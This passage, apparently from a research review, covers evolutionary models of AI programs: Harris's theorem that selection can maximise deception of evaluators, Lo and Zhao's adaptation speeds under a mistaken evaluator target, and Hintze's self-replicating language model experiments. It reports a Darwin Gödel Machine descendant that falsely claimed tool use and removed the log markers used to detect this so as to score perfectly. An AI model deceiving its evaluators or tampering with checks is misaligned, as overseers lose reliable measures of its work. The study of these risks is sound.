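To see why this works, suppose that the highest reachable fitness is 2 and that at least 10% of every program's successors are locked copies. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 per generation, so programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply more slowly. Unlocked programs may have a higher fitness, but at least 10% of their successors are locked, so the unlocked group multiplies by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The locked copies above 1.9 therefore take over, and the same argument works for thresholds closer to 2.

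A weaker condition is that every program has at least a 10% chance of a successor as fit as itself. In the same example, this guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least 0.2, a tenth of the maximum. Unlike a locked copy, an equally fit successor may design failures.

So Harris recovers rising fitness by bringing back exact copying, and the population ends up almost entirely made up of programs that no longer design anything new. To meet the condition, somebody must keep giving a fixed proportion of resources to unchanged copies whenever a program produces successors, so storing old weights is not enough.

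If fitness has no upper limit, even locking does not remove the failures. Each new record holder can be so successful that it outgrows all earlier locked copies, while almost 90% of its own successors fail. Average fitness rises above any given level from time to time, although most programs at a particular moment may be useless. Harris leaves open whether the average can also keep returning to low levels.

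### Selection for deceiving evaluators

Fitness in this model is whatever makes people allocate computing power to a program, which need not be what is good for them. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and what it gains by deceiving its evaluators. Harris proves that both traits reach their maximum if successors inherit them independently and locking and an upper limit hold as before. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2, average fitness approaches 12, which requires both contributions to reach their maximum. Evaluators would then overrate the average program by 2.

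The proof assumes that deception does not reduce capability. If both draw on the same resources, a population may end up with less of one or the other. If evaluators punish the deception they discover, the theorem still implies that selection maximises deception's net contribution to fitness. This favours honesty unless some form of deception usually goes undetected, like the defectors that a developer's inspections miss.

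Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving people, though they could still exploit flaws in the tests. Even if the tests are perfect and nearly all programs have the highest fitness, the expected outcome may be terrible if one rare program could cause unlimited harm.

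Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Programs do not communicate, compete strategically or adjust their designs to what others are doing, and no successor can combine the code of two predecessors. Each program's fitness is also fixed, so the model contains no game. We cannot use its theorems to predict whether a designed successor would invade a population of Hawks and Doves, where an individual's success depends on the strategies of the others.

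### Three speeds of adaptation

Harris shows where a population ends up but not how soon. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate speeds in the Brennan–Lo growth model, where a lineage grows fastest if it divides its members between two actions in proportion to the odds that each succeeds. Suppose that the odds of the first action suddenly change. A lineage that chooses it with probability f, when the new odds are p, then grows more slowly than the best possible lineage by

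p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

per generation. This loss is zero only at f = p. Lo and Zhao compare how quickly it shrinks in a population where a few individuals already have the best behaviour for the new odds and the rest still have the old one:

- *Selection alone.* Nobody's inherited behaviour changes, but the better lineage grows faster. If Δ is the initial loss of the old lineage, the population's loss shrinks at the rate 2Δ.
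- *Inherited learning.* In each generation, the old lineage closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and passes the improvement on. The rate is −2·ln(1 − λ).
- *Search.* Before learning, each agent also generates n variants of itself, and an evaluator keeps the best. In the easiest case, where a single variant can close any fraction of the gap, this adds 2·(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) to the rate.

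If the odds shift from 0.5 to 0.8, Δ is 0.193. With 30% learning and five variants, the long-run rates are:

| Mechanism | Rate per generation | Typical loss left after one more generation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.39 | 68% |
| With inherited learning | 0.71 | 49% |
| With learning and search | 5.28 | 0.5% |

The factor of 2 appears in every formula because the loss is nearly proportional to the square of the remaining gap. If learning reduces the gap to 70% of its original size, the loss falls to about 49%.

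Each additional variant raises the rate by less than the one before. In the example, ten variants instead of five raise the rate only from 5.28 to 6.57. On harder problems, the rate also has a ceiling. If one variant can close at most half of the gap, five variants give a rate of 1.80, and no number of variants can raise it above 2.10. When each variant has a cost, agents that minimise the total cost of adapting therefore try fewer variants on harder problems. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, the best number of variants falls from nine in the easiest case to three when a variant can close at most a fifth of the gap.

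Selection also needs time to make a rare type common. Lo and Zhao simulated a smaller shift, from 0.4 to 0.6, in a population where one individual in 10,000 already had the best behaviour. Selection alone took about 145 generations to cut the loss to 1% of its initial value. Inherited learning of 10% took 22 generations, and adding a single variant that could close at most half of the gap reduced this to about 6. If nobody has the best behaviour at the start, selection alone never produces it, because the model has no mutation.

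A little learning can be slower in the long run than no learning. For the shift from 0.5 to 0.8, learning is faster than selection alone only if it closes more than 17.5% of the gap per generation. At 10%, the rate is 0.21, compared with 0.39 for selection alone. Even slow learning makes the two lineages more alike, which gradually removes the differences that selection acts on.

Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction, unlike undirected mutations. If each of the five variants instead had an even chance of moving the wrong way, and the agent kept its old behaviour when all of them did, the rate would fall only from 5.28 to about 3.90, still ten times that of selection alone. It would stay high because the evaluator discards the bad variants and because the steps shrink in proportion to the remaining gap. If steps had a fixed size, more of them would overshoot as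 the gap closed, as mutations do near a singular strategy in the canonical equation.

### Improving toward the wrong target

Now suppose the evaluator has the wrong target. The true odds are 0.8, but search and learning move behaviour toward 0.7. Progress measured by the evaluator is as fast as before, at a rate of 5.28, but the true loss of the learning lineage stops falling at about 0.026, or 13% of its initial value. Generating more variants brings the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. With a target of 0.3, the true loss would rise from 0.19 to 0.53, so the lineage would have done better not to adapt.

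Selection still depends on actual success, so the few individuals that had the right behaviour from the start eventually take over. With a target of 0.7, the population's loss then shrinks at a rate of only 0.05, less than a seventh of the rate for selection alone, because the misdirected lineage has become good enough to be hard to displace. The correction takes longer when the error in the target is smaller, and it doesn't happen if no individual has kept the right behaviour.

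The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments provide a real example of a flawed test. Agents sometimes claimed to have used software tools that they had not used, and the evaluation used special markers in the logs to detect this. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. The scoring was automatic, so Harris's proposal to replace human judgment with objective tests would not have prevented this.

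Lo and Zhao's model holds learning ability, the reach of each variant and the evaluator's target constant. A system that also became better at improving itself could adapt faster than these formulas predict, in the right direction or the wrong one. Lo and Zhao leave this feedback to future work.

### Language models that reproduce

Both models assume that successors inherit something useful. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested in a closed environment whether language models can reproduce in a way that allows them to evolve. Most of these language models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, and the outcome depended on what the offspring inherited.

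A model that copies its own weights exactly produces no variation. Selection can still favour one existing model over another, but the lineage cannot adapt. In the dispute over whether AI is close to uncontrolled evolution, Müller and colleagues had pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. If the copies are exact, the experiments show reproduction without the variation that evolution also needs. They base part of their case on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm.

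Variation appears if each model writes out an inherited text and a training run builds the next model from it. In one lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring in each generation inherited an exact copy of the text. All the others had errors that left them unable to reproduce, because the text was almost entirely computer code. The errors were undirected and changed only a few characters, but their effects were too large for the canonical equation, which requires mutations with small effects.

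Hintze added passages that models copied but never executed, and copying errors in them did no harm. In one offspring "ever" had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change. Such errors can accumulate by neutral drift. In another lineage, 26 of 100 stored facts had changed after 300 steps because selection did not act on them.

Selection can make mutation rare even when it is common at first. Hintze started a population of 100 with a text that models copied exactly only 5.5% of the time. In the next few generations, as few as 7 of the 100 could reproduce. Two mutations that improved copying then spread through the population, and after 16 generations exact copies made up 92% of offspring. The transmission term was strongly negative at the start, and types that reduced the damage left more surviving descendants.

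An earlier version of this experiment shows the danger of measuring fitness wrongly. Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17, and the population died out in the next generation, as it does when Hamilton's Y chromosome spreads.

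Models can also copy their weights with random changes, which requires no retraining. Hintze let 400 populations evolve this way for up to 5,000 generations on a simple task, catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. Their average score rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations collapsed because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Another 12 stopped changing because a mutation had disabled the step that alters the weights. To prevent this, Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero in 80 more populations, all of which died out.

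The frozen models resemble Harris's locked copies, but they did not preserve the highest reachable fitness. Harris's equations treat the population as effectively infinite, so some unlocked programs always remain to find improvements. In a population of 100, exact copies can fill the whole population before any program has found a good solution, which ends the search.

One lineage did solve the block-catching task perfectly, in 107 steps, though the program it evolved was narrow and the task was simple. The lineage inherited a text, and nearly all the variation was in the part that solved the task, so few mutations damaged the ability to reproduce. The mutations were still undirected, but the design determined where they occurred.

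A text of reasonable length cannot hold everything a larger model has learned, so Hintze trained an offspring on samples of its parent's output. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. After training on two billion tokens, the offspring copied the inherited text almost perfectly but had only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on benchmarks. The losses were greatest for text unlike the parent's usual output. If the next generation also kept only a third, it would have a ninth of the original parent's advantage, but Hintze measured only one generation. Making even this weak copy took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, and Hintze considers evolving a population of good copies infeasible for now.

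These experiments cover one real language model, one of the smallest available, and a limited range of tiny ones. Hintze did not test lineages that copy their weights and then fine-tune the copy on inherited and varied training data, which is closer to how companies already update their models. Offspring would then inherit what their parents had learned, as in Lo and Zhao's second mechanism. They would not need training from scratch, and random mutation would no longer be the main source of change.
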